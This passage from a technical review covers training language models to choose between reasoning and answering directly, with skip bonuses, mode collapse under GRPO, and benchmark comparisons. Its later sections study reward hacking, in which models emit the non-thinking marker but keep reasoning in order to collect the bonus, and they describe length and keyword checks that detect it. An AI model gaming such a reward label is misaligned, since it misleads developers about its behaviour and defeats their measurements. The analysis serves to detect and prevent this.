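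Comparing a model with its version from before training hides more of the accuracy lost to skipping than averaging does. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raises accuracy by itself, so a model can lose accuracy by skipping and still beat the earlier version. The run without a bonus (δ = 0) gained 5.5 points on average, enough to hide any smaller loss, and its answers were a third shorter. At δ = 0.05, the model was 2.4 points better than before training but 3.1 points worse than the run without a bonus. At δ = 0.1, it was 6.0 points worse than that run.

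Someone deciding whether to replace the old model with the new one can reasonably compare the two. Measuring the effect of the bonus requires comparing the new model with the δ = 0 run, which was otherwise trained the same way. This comparison doesn't show how the model would have performed had it always reasoned, because the δ = 0 run could also skip thinking, and AdaptThink forced half of its training answers to do so.

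*HiPO* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) included a model that always reasoned. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on examples with full reasoning, scored 82.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Further training with GRPO, with no bonus for skipping, raised this to 95.1%. Their reproduction of AdaptThink scored 85.4% while skipping reasoning on 84% of the problems. It therefore looks 2.5 points better when compared with the fine-tuned model, but 9.7 points worse when compared with that model after GRPO.

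This comparison isolates the effect of the bonus less well than the δ sweep does, because the methods also differ in other ways. The 95.1% may also be unusually high. When Deng and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on both thinking and non-thinking examples, its HumanEval score fell from 88.4% to 87.8% after GRPO. The gap is smaller across all seven of their benchmarks, where the always-thinking model averaged 73.8% before GRPO and 76.3% after it, and AdaptThink averaged 73.8%.

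### The case for a moderate bonus

Zhang and colleagues used δ = 0.05 for their main models, and a defender of skip bonuses would point to those. The 1.5B model's answers became 53% shorter, and it was more accurate than the original on all three problem sets. A 7B model, trained the same way, did as well:

| 7B model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, thinking | 87.9% | 90.2% | 53.5% |
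| Accuracy with AdaptThink | 91.0% | 92.0% | 55.6% |
| Skip rate with AdaptThink | 99.6% | 76.6% | 6.3% |

The model's answers were 40% shorter on average. As a developer would hope, it almost never reasoned on grade-school arithmetic and did so on nearly every olympiad-level problem. Within MATH500, it also reasoned more often as the difficulty level rose.

Both models were trained only on mathematics, but they also did not skip reasoning indiscriminately on other subjects. When Zhang and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they skipped reasoning on only 16% of the questions. The 7B model's accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% before training to 63.6% after, and the 1.5B model's rose from 35.7% to 42.2%.

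The bonus can also be defended against the stricter baseline of δ = 0. On AIME, the 1.5B model used 28% fewer tokens at δ = 0.05 than at δ = 0 and was 3.8 points less accurate. That may be a good trade-off for an operator with a large computing bill and few olympiad problems to answer.

The missing baseline matters most for the 7B results, which are the best part of this case. Zhang and colleagues ran the sweep only on the smaller model, so it is unclear whether the 7B model's 2.3-point average gain would have been larger without the bonus. They also chose which training checkpoints to report, step 300 for the small model and step 150 for the large one, because accuracy and length were well balanced there. With the same bonus, the 7B model skipped reasoning on 6.3% of AIME problems and the 1.5B model on 40.4%, so a value of δ that looks safe on one model may not be safe on another.

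A later replication by Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, supports the defenders. They trained AdaptThink from different starting models, Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, which they had first fine-tuned to use both modes. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model scored 25.6%, compared with 25.7% for a version that always thought, and the 7B model scored 65.2%, compared with 65.6%. Answers were 38% and 40% shorter on average. The skip rates on AIME were 4.2% and 12.1%, so this 1.5B model skipped about a tenth as often as the one Zhang and colleagues trained. Such low skip rates leave little opportunity for under-thinking on AIME. The always-thinking versions also appear to have had no reinforcement learning, so this comparison has the same baseline problem.

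Xu and colleagues also propose a bonus. They compute the ordinary GRPO advantage from correctness alone, then add a small δ to correct non-thinking answers. Because δ is added after the division by the standard deviation, that division cannot inflate it. If every answer in a group is right, the thinking answers keep an advantage of zero and the non-thinking ones get δ. The method also stops long answers from losing influence during training. It scored 28.1% and 69.2% on AIME 2024, about three and four points more than AdaptThink. Skip rates were nearly the same, so the extra accuracy probably came from better answers within each mode.

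### When2Think tests the rivals again

*When2Think*, published in September 2026, compares AdaptThink with several other efficiency methods under the same test conditions. All the models in the table have 1.5 billion parameters. LC-R1, ThinkPrune and Laser shorten the reasoning without offering a non-thinking mode, while AdaptThink and Thinkless train the model to choose whether to think. DeepScaleR-Preview is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems as AdaptThink, but without a skip bonus.

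The AIME column gives Pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts is right. The MATH-500 column covers only level 5, the hardest, with one attempt per problem. Both columns show the mean and standard deviation over five rounds of sampling.

| Model | AIME 2024, Pass@3 | AIME tokens per answer | MATH-500 level 5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0 ± 2.8 | 14,195 | 71.0 ± 2.3 |
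| DeepScaleR-Preview | 58.0 ± 5.6 | 8,473 | 75.8 ± 2.1 |
| LC-R1 | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 7,972 | 59.3 ± 2.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 46.0 ± 4.3 | 6,236 | 66.6 ± 4.3 |
| Laser | 45.3 ± 3.8 | 8,425 | 69.6 ± 3.3 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 44.7 ± 4.5 | 5,806 | 65.2 ± 3.2 |
| Thinkless | 46.7 ± 4.1 | 11,023 | 71.3 ± 3.4 |
| When2Think | 56.0 ± 2.8 | 10,236 | 70.7 ± 2.9 |

*When2Think* cites the AIME losses of LC-R1 (10.0 points) and AdaptThink (1.3 points) as examples of the "efficiency tax" on hard problems. With five rounds of sampling, the standard error on each difference is about 2.5 points, so AdaptThink's loss could easily be noise. LC-R1's loss is clear, but LC-R1 shortens its reasoning and never skips it, so the loss is evidence about shortened reasoning rather than skip bonuses.

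On level 5 of MATH-500, AdaptThink scored 5.8 points below the original model, a gap of more than three standard errors. It matched or beat the original on the four easier levels. The contrast with AIME may be partly due to the scoring. If skipping lowers the chance of solving a problem from 0.9 to 0.6, Pass@3 falls only from 0.999 to 0.936, because three attempts usually include a right one. But Pass@3 can magnify a loss on problems the model seldom solves, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

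One of AdaptThink's better results in the same evaluation came on 674 olympiad problems from OlympiadBench. It skipped reasoning 80.5% of the time and cut the average answer by about two thirds, from 8,634 tokens to 3,004. Its Pass@3 was 58.4%, compared with 58.8% for the original model. DeepScaleR-Preview reached 62.8% with 5,215 tokens, so AdaptThink used about 42% fewer tokens than that model but scored 4.4 points lower.

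The result for *When2Think*'s own method also depends on the baseline. On AIME 2024, it scored 10.0 points higher than the original model and used 28% fewer tokens, which its developers present as a reduction of the efficiency tax. DeepScaleR-Preview scored slightly higher with fewer tokens than When2Think, although the difference in accuracy is well within noise. On level 5 of MATH-500, When2Think matched the original model and scored 5.1 points below DeepScaleR-Preview. Most of its AIME gain would therefore be expected from training on correct answers. This gain is not evidence that the model chose its mode well, since the model reasoned on every AIME problem.

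DeepScaleR-Preview is an imperfect control, because its training recipe differed in other ways. The ± figures also leave out some of the uncertainty. When2Think trained each version of its model once, with a single random seed, so the five rounds measure only how much the answers vary.

In one set of runs, they gave non-thinking answers a separate bonus and varied its size, keeping the rest of the reward fixed. Larger bonuses tended to give lower accuracy during training, and the final method leaves out the separate bonus. The accuracy result agrees with the AdaptThink sweep, which used the same 1.5B starting model and training problems.

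### Larger models and other tasks

The sweep covers one small model and one subject. Larger models might lose less by skipping, since they solve more problems directly, and existing results are mostly encouraging. In *When2Think*'s tests, the 7B version of AdaptThink scored 68.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% for its original model, though the original's score varied by 8.5 points between rounds.

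Deng and colleagues tested HiPO, which gives a very small bonus for skipping reasoning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. If the average reward for non-thinking answers to a problem is lower than the average for thinking answers, but by no more than 1% of the thinking average, HiPO adds that 1% to the non-thinking average. After this training, Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 82% of HumanEval and scored 92.7%, compared with 92.1% for the fine-tuned model it started from. On MBPP, another programming set, it skipped 76% and improved from 78.4% to 84.4%. On AIME 2024 it skipped only 2%. At this size Deng and colleagues compare HiPO only with fine-tuned models, so gains from reinforcement learning could again be masking any harm from the bonus.

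*ThinkJev* (2026) suggests how often a larger model can skip reasoning without losing much accuracy. It uses a gate to decide which questions a model should reason about, and has not been shown to involve a skip bonus. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 70.6% when it answered at once and 94.8% when it always reasoned. With the gate, it reasoned on 53.9% of the questions and scored 94.4%. Skipping nearly half the questions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though reasoning added 24 points overall, so a bonus that produced the same choices would do almost no harm.

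Outside mathematics and programming, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose and fill in tool calls for a simulated online shop, such as product searches and account look-ups. Their reward charges for reasoning:

reward = correct − α × solve rate × sentences of reasoning

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the solve rate is the share of sampled answers to the same request that were right. An empty thinking block incurs no penalty. If the formula is used directly as a reward, with α = 0.01 and a solve rate of 0.9, ten sentences of reasoning must raise accuracy by at least nine percentage points to offset their penalty. The penalty is smaller on requests the model usually gets wrong. Ada-RS then trains mainly on the answers, or pairs of answers, that this reward favours.

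Ge and colleagues tested two versions on 2,510 tool calls. The one trained on preference pairs thought before 6.1% of the calls and got 89.2% right. The other, trained with a relative of GRPO, thought before 4.2% and got 88.0% right. Dividing the average number of reasoning tokens per call by these rates shows that the preference-trained model had practically stopped reasoning, since it wrote only about 15 tokens each time it thought, while the other wrote around 900.

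Reducing the penalty lowered accuracy here, the opposite of what happened in the AdaptThink sweep, so a weaker incentive to skip is not always safer. When Ge and colleagues cut α from 0.005 to 0.001 in the GRPO-like version, the model thought before 94% of calls and accuracy dropped to 73.4%. They attribute such results to unstable or excessive reasoning. But the thinking was very short, about 44 tokens per call, so this is weak evidence that proper reasoning hurts accuracy.

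A single tool call is also an easy place to skip reasoning. Ge and colleagues scored each call separately and did not measure whether the customer's request was eventually resolved. The preference-trained model still got about 270 calls wrong, and readers can't tell from the overall accuracy how many of those it would have got right by reasoning.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did measure success on whole tasks. They used AdaptThink to train Qwen3.5-9B as an agent (a model that takes a series of actions) on four benchmarks, including simulated science experiments and web shopping. Success on the science tasks rose from 18.5% to 64.5%, while reasoning fell from 2,210 to 1,252 tokens per attempt. The 46-point gain must come mainly from learning the tasks, and it could hide a substantial loss from skipping reasoning.

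Cheng and colleagues made the fairer comparison for their own method, RACE, testing it against a model that had ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same tasks. RACE gives no bonus for skipping. It takes a successful attempt, removes the reasoning before one action, and checks how likely the model still is to take that action and each later one. It trains the model to skip reasoning at that point only if none of these likelihoods falls by more than a set amount. The RACE model's success rates were comparable to the ordinarily trained model's, and it used between 32% and 80% fewer reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark.

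## Training runs in which the choice of mode collapses

AdaptThink's models still used both modes at the end of training, even with the largest bonus. In other training runs, the model ended up using one mode for nearly every problem, a failure known as mode collapse. A model that collapses into non-thinking mode under-thinks on every problem it could solve only by reasoning, even if the reward on that problem favours thinking.

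### How one mode takes over

Suppose a model skips reasoning with probability q, and skipping earns R_N on average while thinking earns R_T. The expected reward is q × R_N + (1 − q) × R_T. If a single logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) controls the choice, training moves it in proportion to

q × (1 − q) × (R_N − R_T)

This expression has no term that moves q back toward the middle. If one mode yields slightly more reward, training makes the model sample it more often, which reinforces it further, until q is close to 0 or 1. *Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation* (2026) calls this process "routing collapse" and adds that it is stronger in small distilled models that start with a strong tendency toward long reasoning.

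For any single problem, training should make the model settle on the mode that earns more reward. Settling on one mode becomes a failure when the model cannot yet distinguish between problems, because it then applies the same preference to all of them.

Recovery is difficult because the model rarely tries the other mode. If it thinks only 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of including one with thinking. On a hard problem where skipping always fails, the other 92% of groups contain eight wrong answers with the same reward, so they give no training signal. The model can therefore keep skipping reasoning on a problem where thinking would earn a much higher reward.

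### AutoThink collapsed in both directions

Tu and colleagues produced both kinds of collapse with the same 1.5B model. Under AutoThink's plain rewards, the model quickly learned to think on every problem. When they added a length term to the reward to encourage brevity, the model stopped thinking on any problem.

The length term from AutoThink's third stage, applied only to correct answers, is much too small to close the gap between the average rewards for thinking and for skipping before training.

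GRPO's rescaling may explain the reversal. If all the answers in a group are right and used thinking, their rewards differ only in the length term, which GRPO inflates as it does a small skip bonus. Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they show one training curve per reward. Still, the payoffs alone were a poor guide to the direction of collapse. A developer who adds a small length term to a reward that has produced too much thinking could end up with a model that never thinks.

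Batch reward balancing counters the collapse by lowering the rewards for whichever mode produces more than half of the answers in a batch. This adds the pressure toward an even mix that training otherwise lacks. In an ablation, which compared training with and without the balancing, the model kept using both modes when balancing was applied. The method also worked on Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a stronger model that at first reasoned in almost every answer, where non-thinking answers became common between training steps 100 and 200.

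### Thinkless and the length of the answer

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trace collapse to the way GRPO averages over tokens. Their model begins each answer with a mode token, which announces either a short answer or a long one with reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on paired examples of both kinds, then applied reinforcement learning with a higher reward for right short answers. Their diagnosis runs as follows:

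1. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then divides the answer's total training signal by its length. The mode token in an answer with T further tokens gets a weight of 1/(T + 1).
2. Thinking answers are much longer. After fine-tuning, one version of the model averaged 989 tokens on MATH-500 in short mode and 6,209 in thinking mode.
3. A short answer therefore moves its mode token about six times as far as a thinking answer with the same advantage.
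4. Short answers dominate the updates, and the model drifts toward short mode.

Within 120 updates of standard GRPO, the number of answers with thinking fell below 10 out of the 1,024 in each update. The model used short mode for both easy and hard problems.

The last step of the diagnosis needs more support. GRPO divides penalties by length too, so a wrong short answer also pushes the model away from short mode six times as hard. On a single problem, if all answers in a mode have the same length, the division changes how fast the model learns but not which mode it moves toward.

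The direction of the collapse can change when the model treats different problems alike. Easy problems get shorter answers in both modes, so they move the mode token further. At the average lengths Fang and colleagues report, and with both modes equally common, the same difference in reward moves the token about nine times as far on a GSM8K problem as on an AIME problem. A small advantage for skipping reasoning on easy problems can then outweigh a large advantage for thinking on hard ones.

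Dividing by length also makes a collapse into skipping harder to reverse. Suppose a group has seven failed short answers and one successful thinking answer. With the MATH-500 lengths, and ignoring the skip bonus, this group moves the model toward thinking only about 30% as far as a group with one successful short answer and seven failed thinking answers would move it toward skipping. This is because much of the signal comes from the one success, which in the first group is the long answer and is therefore divided by a larger number.

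Fang and colleagues fixed this with a decoupled loss, which gives the mode token a constant weight of 1/1000 and averages the remaining tokens separately. The new weight is close to the token's previous weight in a short MATH-500 answer, and about six times its previous weight in a thinking answer.

With the decoupled loss, the model at first used thinking mode more often because it was more accurate. As its short answers improved, it moved back toward short mode on the easier problems. The final model used thinking mode on all of AIME 2024, 52% of MATH-500 and 13% of GSM8K. Its MATH-500 accuracy was 81.8%, below the original model's 86.1%. Some of that drop probably came from the fine-tuning, since thinking mode scored only about 83% afterward.

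The weight can also be too large. When it was 0.5 instead of 0.001, the model settled its choices of mode sooner. Fang and colleagues warn that the model then sends problems to thinking mode before its short answers have had time to improve, which leads to over-thinking.

### A collapse without an obvious skip bonus

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, found a similar collapse in models that answer questions about charts and scanned documents. They fine-tuned the models on examples in both modes and then applied GRPO. The models soon gave non-thinking answers to every question, however complex. They too attribute the collapse to length, since a short answer receives more reward per token.

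The reported answer rewards depend on correctness and format and include no bonus for skipping reasoning, so this failure does not seem to require one. The starting point may have contributed. Before reinforcement learning began, one fine-tuned model thought on only 9% of ChartQA, a set of fairly easy chart questions, and 10% of OCR-Reasoning, a harder set.

AdaThinking-E trains the mode token with its own reward, separate from the reward for the rest of the answer. Leaving aside a term that keeps the first token a valid mode token, the reward is

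w × [(1 − a) × H + a × (1 − H)]

H is the entropy of the choice, which is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. The coefficient a rises from about 0.02 to almost 1 during training, so the model is rewarded more for being undecided at first and for being decided later. The weight w is usually larger for the mode that got more answers right in the group. When both modes do about equally well, w generally favours thinking if accuracy is low and skipping otherwise.

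In an ablation that changed only the schedule, Wang and colleagues rewarded certainty from the start, and the model never thought on either OCR-Reasoning or ChartQA. It scored 18.7% on OCR-Reasoning. With their best overall schedule, it thought on 62% of the OCR-Reasoning questions and scored 26.5%. The two schedules' ChartQA scores differed by only 1.3 points, so a developer who tested mainly on easy questions might hardly notice the collapse.

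### Right answers that training discourages

Xu and colleagues point out that a skip bonus can also make GRPO discourage correct reasoning. Suppose six short answers are right and earn 1, one thinking answer is right and earns 0.8, and one answer is wrong and earns 0. The group mean is 0.85, so the right thinking answer has a negative advantage. GRPO applies that advantage to every token in the answer, so training makes both the decision to reason and the successful reasoning steps less likely. This could weaken thinking mode and make skipping look even better.

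Their advantage shaping avoids this by adding the bonus only after calculating the advantages. In the ablation, the model trained with shaping wrote longer answers early on, then shortened them to about the same length as those of the model trained without it. The model trained with shaping was also consistently more accurate on AIME 2024. Because the two models' answers ended up similar in length, the model without shaping probably did not collapse. The result is better evidence that the negative advantages slow learning than that they cause collapse.

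Xu and colleagues also changed how much influence long answers have by weighting each token by its answer's length raised to the power −β. Setting β to 1 reproduces GRPO's preference for short answers, and setting it to 0 gives all tokens equal weight. Values near 1 led to more skipping, values near 0 led to more thinking, and 0.4 gave the best balance. At 0.4, a token in a 989-token answer counts about twice as much as one in a 6,209-token answer, compared with about six times as much when β is 1.

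They boosted the mode token's training signal separately. Without the boost, the share of each mode hardly changed during training. Multiplying the signal by 10 let the model learn to choose a mode, but larger factors made it send solvable problems to thinking mode too early, a risk Fang and colleagues also describe.

### Collapse from skewed training data

Lou and colleagues trained AdaCoT first on mathematics and then on general tasks. Reasoning helps on almost all of the mathematics problems, so that stage gave the model little incentive to keep skipping it. After the mathematics stage, they tested the model on 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which they had labelled as needing reasoning, and it reasoned on all but about six. They call this decision boundary collapse and warn that a model can also collapse into never reasoning, though they don't demonstrate this. Training data made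 up mostly of easy questions could plausibly cause it.

Their remedy, selective loss masking, excludes the token just after the opening marker from the loss during the mathematics stage. The model still learns to solve problems, but training no longer acts directly on its choice of mode. The model's choices matched the labels on 81.3% of the everyday prompts with masking and 50.6% without it.

Masking also preserves earlier mistakes. The fine-tuned model had skipped reasoning on 38% of the prompts labelled as needing it, and after the mathematics stage with masking it still skipped reasoning on 33%. Some of these skips may have been harmless, since the labels do not show whether reasoning would have improved the answer.

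In the general stage, Lou and colleagues trained the mode choice again, with penalties for omitted and unnecessary reasoning. With a penalty of 0.2 for omitted reasoning and 0.3 for unnecessary reasoning, the model skipped reasoning on 20% of the prompts labelled as needing it. With penalties of 0.3 and 0.1, which should have encouraged more reasoning, it skipped reasoning on 63% of them. Yet on the 15 public benchmarks, this second version reasoned more often than the other three adaptive versions. As with AutoThink's length term, the penalties alone did not predict what the model would do on a given kind of prompt.

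### Starting from a model that always thinks

Zhang and colleagues had to solve the opposite problem before AdaptThink could learn when to skip thinking. Their starting model almost never produced an empty thinking block, so ordinary GRPO would sample only thinking answers and could never reward a non-thinking one.

One method forces half of the training answers to each problem to begin with the marker that closes the reasoning section, and the other half to begin with an ordinary opening word. The model writes the rest of each answer itself. The loss then corrects for the difference between these forced probabilities and the model's own, a technique called importance sampling. Because the method forces both modes throughout training, the model keeps learning from answers in a mode even after it has stopped choosing that mode.

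In the comparison run, the model trained with ordinary GRPO never learned to skip reasoning. Its average answer length on MATH500 fell only to about 3,500 tokens, mainly because fewer answers hit the length limit, and then rose again. AdaptThink brought the average below 2,000.

### Both modes in use, but on the wrong problems

A model can use both modes about equally and still choose no better than chance. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of thinking and non-thinking examples. Before reinforcement learning, it skipped reasoning on 54.2% of AIME 2024 and scored 16.8%. Always thinking scored 25.7% and never thinking 9.1%, so choosing at random with the same skip rate would give

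0.458 × 25.7% + 0.542 × 9.1% = 16.7%

The model's choices were worth essentially nothing. The same calculation for MATH-500 gives 71.9%, and the model scored 72.3%.

AdaThinking-E is an even clearer example, from reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded uncertainty throughout training, the model kept using both modes but skipped reasoning more often on the harder test set. The table compares this model and Xu and colleagues' model with versions trained using the full methods. The easier and harder test sets are MATH-500 and AIME 2024 for Xu and colleagues, and ChartQA and OCR-Reasoning for AdaThinking-E.

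| Model | Skip rate, easier set | Skip rate, harder set | Accuracy, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, balanced fine-tuning only | 42.4% | 54.2% | 16.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, full method | 69.8% | 3.7% | 28.1% |
| AdaThinking-E, uncertainty rewarded throughout | 24.4% | 51.6% | 23.7% |
| AdaThinking-E, full schedule | 75.7% | 38.1% | 26.5% |

Some of the accuracy gains come from better answers within each mode, so they do not isolate the effect of better mode choice. The skip rates show the change in mode choice more directly. A developer who watched only the overall skip rate during training would see that both modes were in use, but not that the model was skipping the harder questions.

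After AutoThink's balanced first stage, the 1.5B model averaged 45.6% across the five mathematics sets, compared with 48.6% when the original model always thought. For DeepScaleR-Preview, the averages were 50.8% and 56.7%. Both models surpassed their original averages only after a second stage, in which Tu and colleagues removed the balancing and allowed longer answers.

Even a balance between thinking and non-thinking answers can be misleading, because the model may write nearly as much in both modes. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) measured the first-stage AutoThink model on AIME 2024 and found that answers labelled non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 for thinking answers.

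Forced half-and-half sampling does not determine the final skip rate either. Zhang and colleagues used it in every run of their bonus sweep, yet the skip rate on AIME still rose from almost zero to 83.5% as the bonus grew.

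## Answers labelled as non-thinking that contain reasoning

A skip bonus rewards answers labelled as non-thinking, and that label usually depends on a single token, the marker that closes the thinking block. A model can produce this marker and then reason inside the answer, which lets it receive the bonus while keeping most of the accuracy that reasoning brings. This hidden reasoning raises the skip rate just as under-thinking does, but without the same loss of accuracy.

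The reward for hiding reasoning can be large. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time when it reasons. Under AutoThink's basic rewards, thinking mode earns 0.9 on average, while the same reasoning placed after the closing marker earns 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7. Answering without any reasoning, at 50% accuracy, earns only 0.5. Under AdaptThink's flat bonus, hidden reasoning earns 0.05 more than open reasoning on problems of any difficulty.

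*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (January 2026) gives an example from an AutoThink model. The problem is to find how long a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model closed the thinking block with its first token, then wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" as it reconsidered, closed the block a second time, and reached the right answer, 204. AutoThink counts this as a correct non-thinking answer, so the reward is 2 instead of the 1 given for a correct thinking answer.

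### How long the "non-thinking" answers are

The same paper measured answer lengths in several published 1.5B models, with room for 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Skip rate, AIME 2024 | Non-thinking tokens, AIME 2024 | Thinking tokens, AIME 2024 | Non-thinking tokens, AMC 2023 | Thinking tokens, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, stage 1 | 22.8% | 10,845 | 11,976 | 3,980 | 10,114 |
| AutoThink, stage 2 | 19.0% | 7,870 | 12,777 | 5,024 | 11,060 |
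| AutoThink, stage 3 | 13.3% | 4,537 | 10,655 | 2,107 | 6,950 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0 | 11.3% | 5,468 | 10,536 | 3,507 | 6,513 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 44.2% | 4,076 | 11,137 | 1,499 | 8,514 |

After AutoThink's first stage, thinking and non-thinking answers were nearly equal in length on AIME, but on the easier AMC problems the non-thinking answers were less than half as long. AdaptThink's answers are harder to interpret, because estimates of how much the untrained model writes with its thinking block closed vary widely. Zhang and colleagues got an average of 2,190 tokens on AIME with a 16,000-token limit, while Tu and colleagues got 5,793 with a different prompt and twice the limit. AdaptThink's 4,076 tokens fall between the two.

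Tu and colleagues also tested this more directly by forcing the 1.5B model, after all three stages of AutoThink, to close the thinking block on every problem. It still scored 32.7% on AIME 2024, with answers averaging 8,668 tokens, compared with 34.6% and 9,514 tokens when it could choose its own mode. Before training, the same model scored 15.8% when prompted not to think.

The model forced to use the non-thinking label has a skip rate of 100% by construction, but it lost only about two points on olympiad problems, which is within sampling error for 30 problems. Anyone who saw only the skip rate would have expected severe under-thinking. Across all five mathematics sets, forcing the label lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 50.9% and reduced length by 8%. Forcing the label does not necessarily remove the reasoning, which also complicates paired mode tests.

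One example problem asks for the result of rotating a complex number by 45 degrees around a given point. Prompted not to think, the untrained model wrote 308 tokens and incorrectly answered 3 − 2i. The AutoThink model's non-thinking answer began "Okay, so I need to find the point w", took 1,013 tokens, and correctly gave 6 − 5i. Its thinking answer was also correct but took 2,841 tokens. Some hidden reasoning is therefore a reasonable compromise between the two modes, although the developer is giving a bonus for reasoning that the model was supposed to omit.

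### What a keyword check found in AdaptThink

Zhang and colleagues checked AdaptThink's non-thinking answers for reasoning by searching for words typical of it, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". For the problems on which the trained model skipped thinking, they compared its answers with the original model's non-thinking answers and with the final solutions the original model wrote after thinking.

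| Text examined | 7B, share with keywords | 7B, average tokens | 1.5B, share with keywords | 1.5B, average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, non-thinking answers | 4.2% | 426 | 7.9% | 826 |
| Original model, non-thinking answers | 0.9% | 341 | 8.2% | 665 |
| Original model, solutions after thinking | 0.7% | 321 | 9.5% | 1,799 |

Keywords became more common only in the 7B model, but both models' non-thinking answers got about a quarter longer. Zhang and colleagues describe the 7B increase as slight, which is fair for the average problem. But if they pooled their three test sets, about three quarters of the 7B answers came from GSM8K, whose grade-school arithmetic problems leave little to reconsider. In that case, the rate could be much higher on the few hard problems where the model skipped reasoning, even though the overall rate is low.

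The choice of keywords matters too. Tu and colleagues measured how often three groups of words appeared per 1,000 tokens in AutoThink's answers to MATH500. Training sharply reduced words of self-doubt and deliberation, especially in non-thinking answers. Words for checking and calculating were slightly more common in non-thinking answers than in thinking ones. Tu and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward focused verification, but they also list reasoning after the closing marker as a limitation of their method.

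### A length limit for each problem

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving no reward to non-thinking answers that contain hidden reasoning, which requires detecting them during training. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* proposes a method, TNT, that detects them by length. A thinking answer has two parts, the exploration inside the thinking block and the solution after it. The length of the solution indicates roughly how long an answer to that problem should be without exploration.

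For each training problem, TNT works as follows:

1. It samples several answers and picks out those in thinking mode.
2. It averages the number of tokens that these answers contain after the closing marker.
3. It doubles that average to get the limit for non-thinking answers. If no sampled answer used thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens.
4. It applies AutoThink's basic rewards, except that any non-thinking answer over the limit gets −2, even if it is right.

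A single limit for all problems would work less well, as two of the paper's examples show. On an easy fraction problem, the original 1.5B model thought for 1,342 tokens and then wrote a 479-token solution. On a hard problem about triples of integers, its solution after thinking took 671 tokens. A uniform limit of twice the hard problem's solution length would be 1,342 tokens, which would have allowed the entire chain of thought on the easy problem. A limit of twice the easy problem's own solution length, 958 tokens, would have excluded that chain of thought.

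The ablation is good evidence that the limit works. When models were trained without it, on AutoThink's basic rewards alone, the share of non-thinking answers containing reasoning keywords rose from 3.9% at training step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. With the limit, the shares at those steps were 0%, 7.2% and 5.1%. These figures are averages over three test sets and exclude AIME, where the models gave too few non-thinking answers. For the final 1.5B model, the paper reports a rate below 10% on every set, including AIME. On AIME 2024, that model's non-thinking answers averaged 995 tokens, but only 1.7% of its answers were non-thinking.

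Thinkless's non-thinking answers contained even less hidden reasoning and were about 400 tokens long. Thinkless relied on fine-tuning with about two million examples, roughly 50 times as many as it used for reinforcement learning. TNT needs no such fine-tuning, and its 1.5B model averaged 41.0% on five mathematics sets, compared with 37.0% for the original model and 36.1% for Thinkless.

### Hidden reasoning without a skip bonus

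The AdaptThink model trained at δ = 0 received no bonus for skipping, yet its non-thinking answers on AIME were longer than those of the model trained at δ = 0.05. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, published in October 2026, suggests why. Its experiments used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models entirely in non-thinking mode. The models could not choose a mode, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

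On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The count of words such as "wait" and "hmm" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer. The paper calls this thinking leakage, because much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode.

Two further measures test that explanation. One uses the original model's own token probabilities to judge how much an answer resembles its thinking. The original model reads the answer twice, once after a prompt that opens a thinking block and once after a prompt with an empty block. The answer's score is

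average over tokens of [log P(token | thinking prompt) − log P(token | non-thinking prompt)]

A higher score means the text is relatively more likely as thinking. The "think win rate" is the chance that a random answer from the trained model scores higher than a random non-thinking answer from the original. Before training, the rate is 50% by definition, and for text from the original model's thinking blocks it is 100%. After training, it rose to 94% for the 8B model's non-thinking answers, 86% for the 4B model's and 84% for the 1.7B model's.

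The other measure looks inside the network. Let v be the average difference in the original model's activations, at a middle layer, when it reads the same text after the thinking prompt rather than the non-thinking one. Let d be the change that training made to the activations on that text, using the non-thinking prompt. The activation shift is

α = (d · v) / |v|²

An α of 0 means no movement toward thinking mode, and an α of 1 means movement equal to the full difference between the modes. α reached 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B and 0.21 in the 1.7B. Longer answers cannot explain the shift because the text is fixed. The 8B model's activations also moved about as far in directions unrelated to v, so training also changed things other than the mode.

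These are correlations, so the paper adds three kinds of intervention:

- **Scaling the weight change.** Multiplying the 8B model's training update by 3 raised its accuracy to 0.72, close to the original's 0.74 in thinking mode. About half of its answers then contained a marker closing a thinking block that the model had never opened. Across all the scaled models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the answer, almost exactly where it falls in thinking mode (92%). Larger multiples reduced accuracy, as more answers ran out of tokens.
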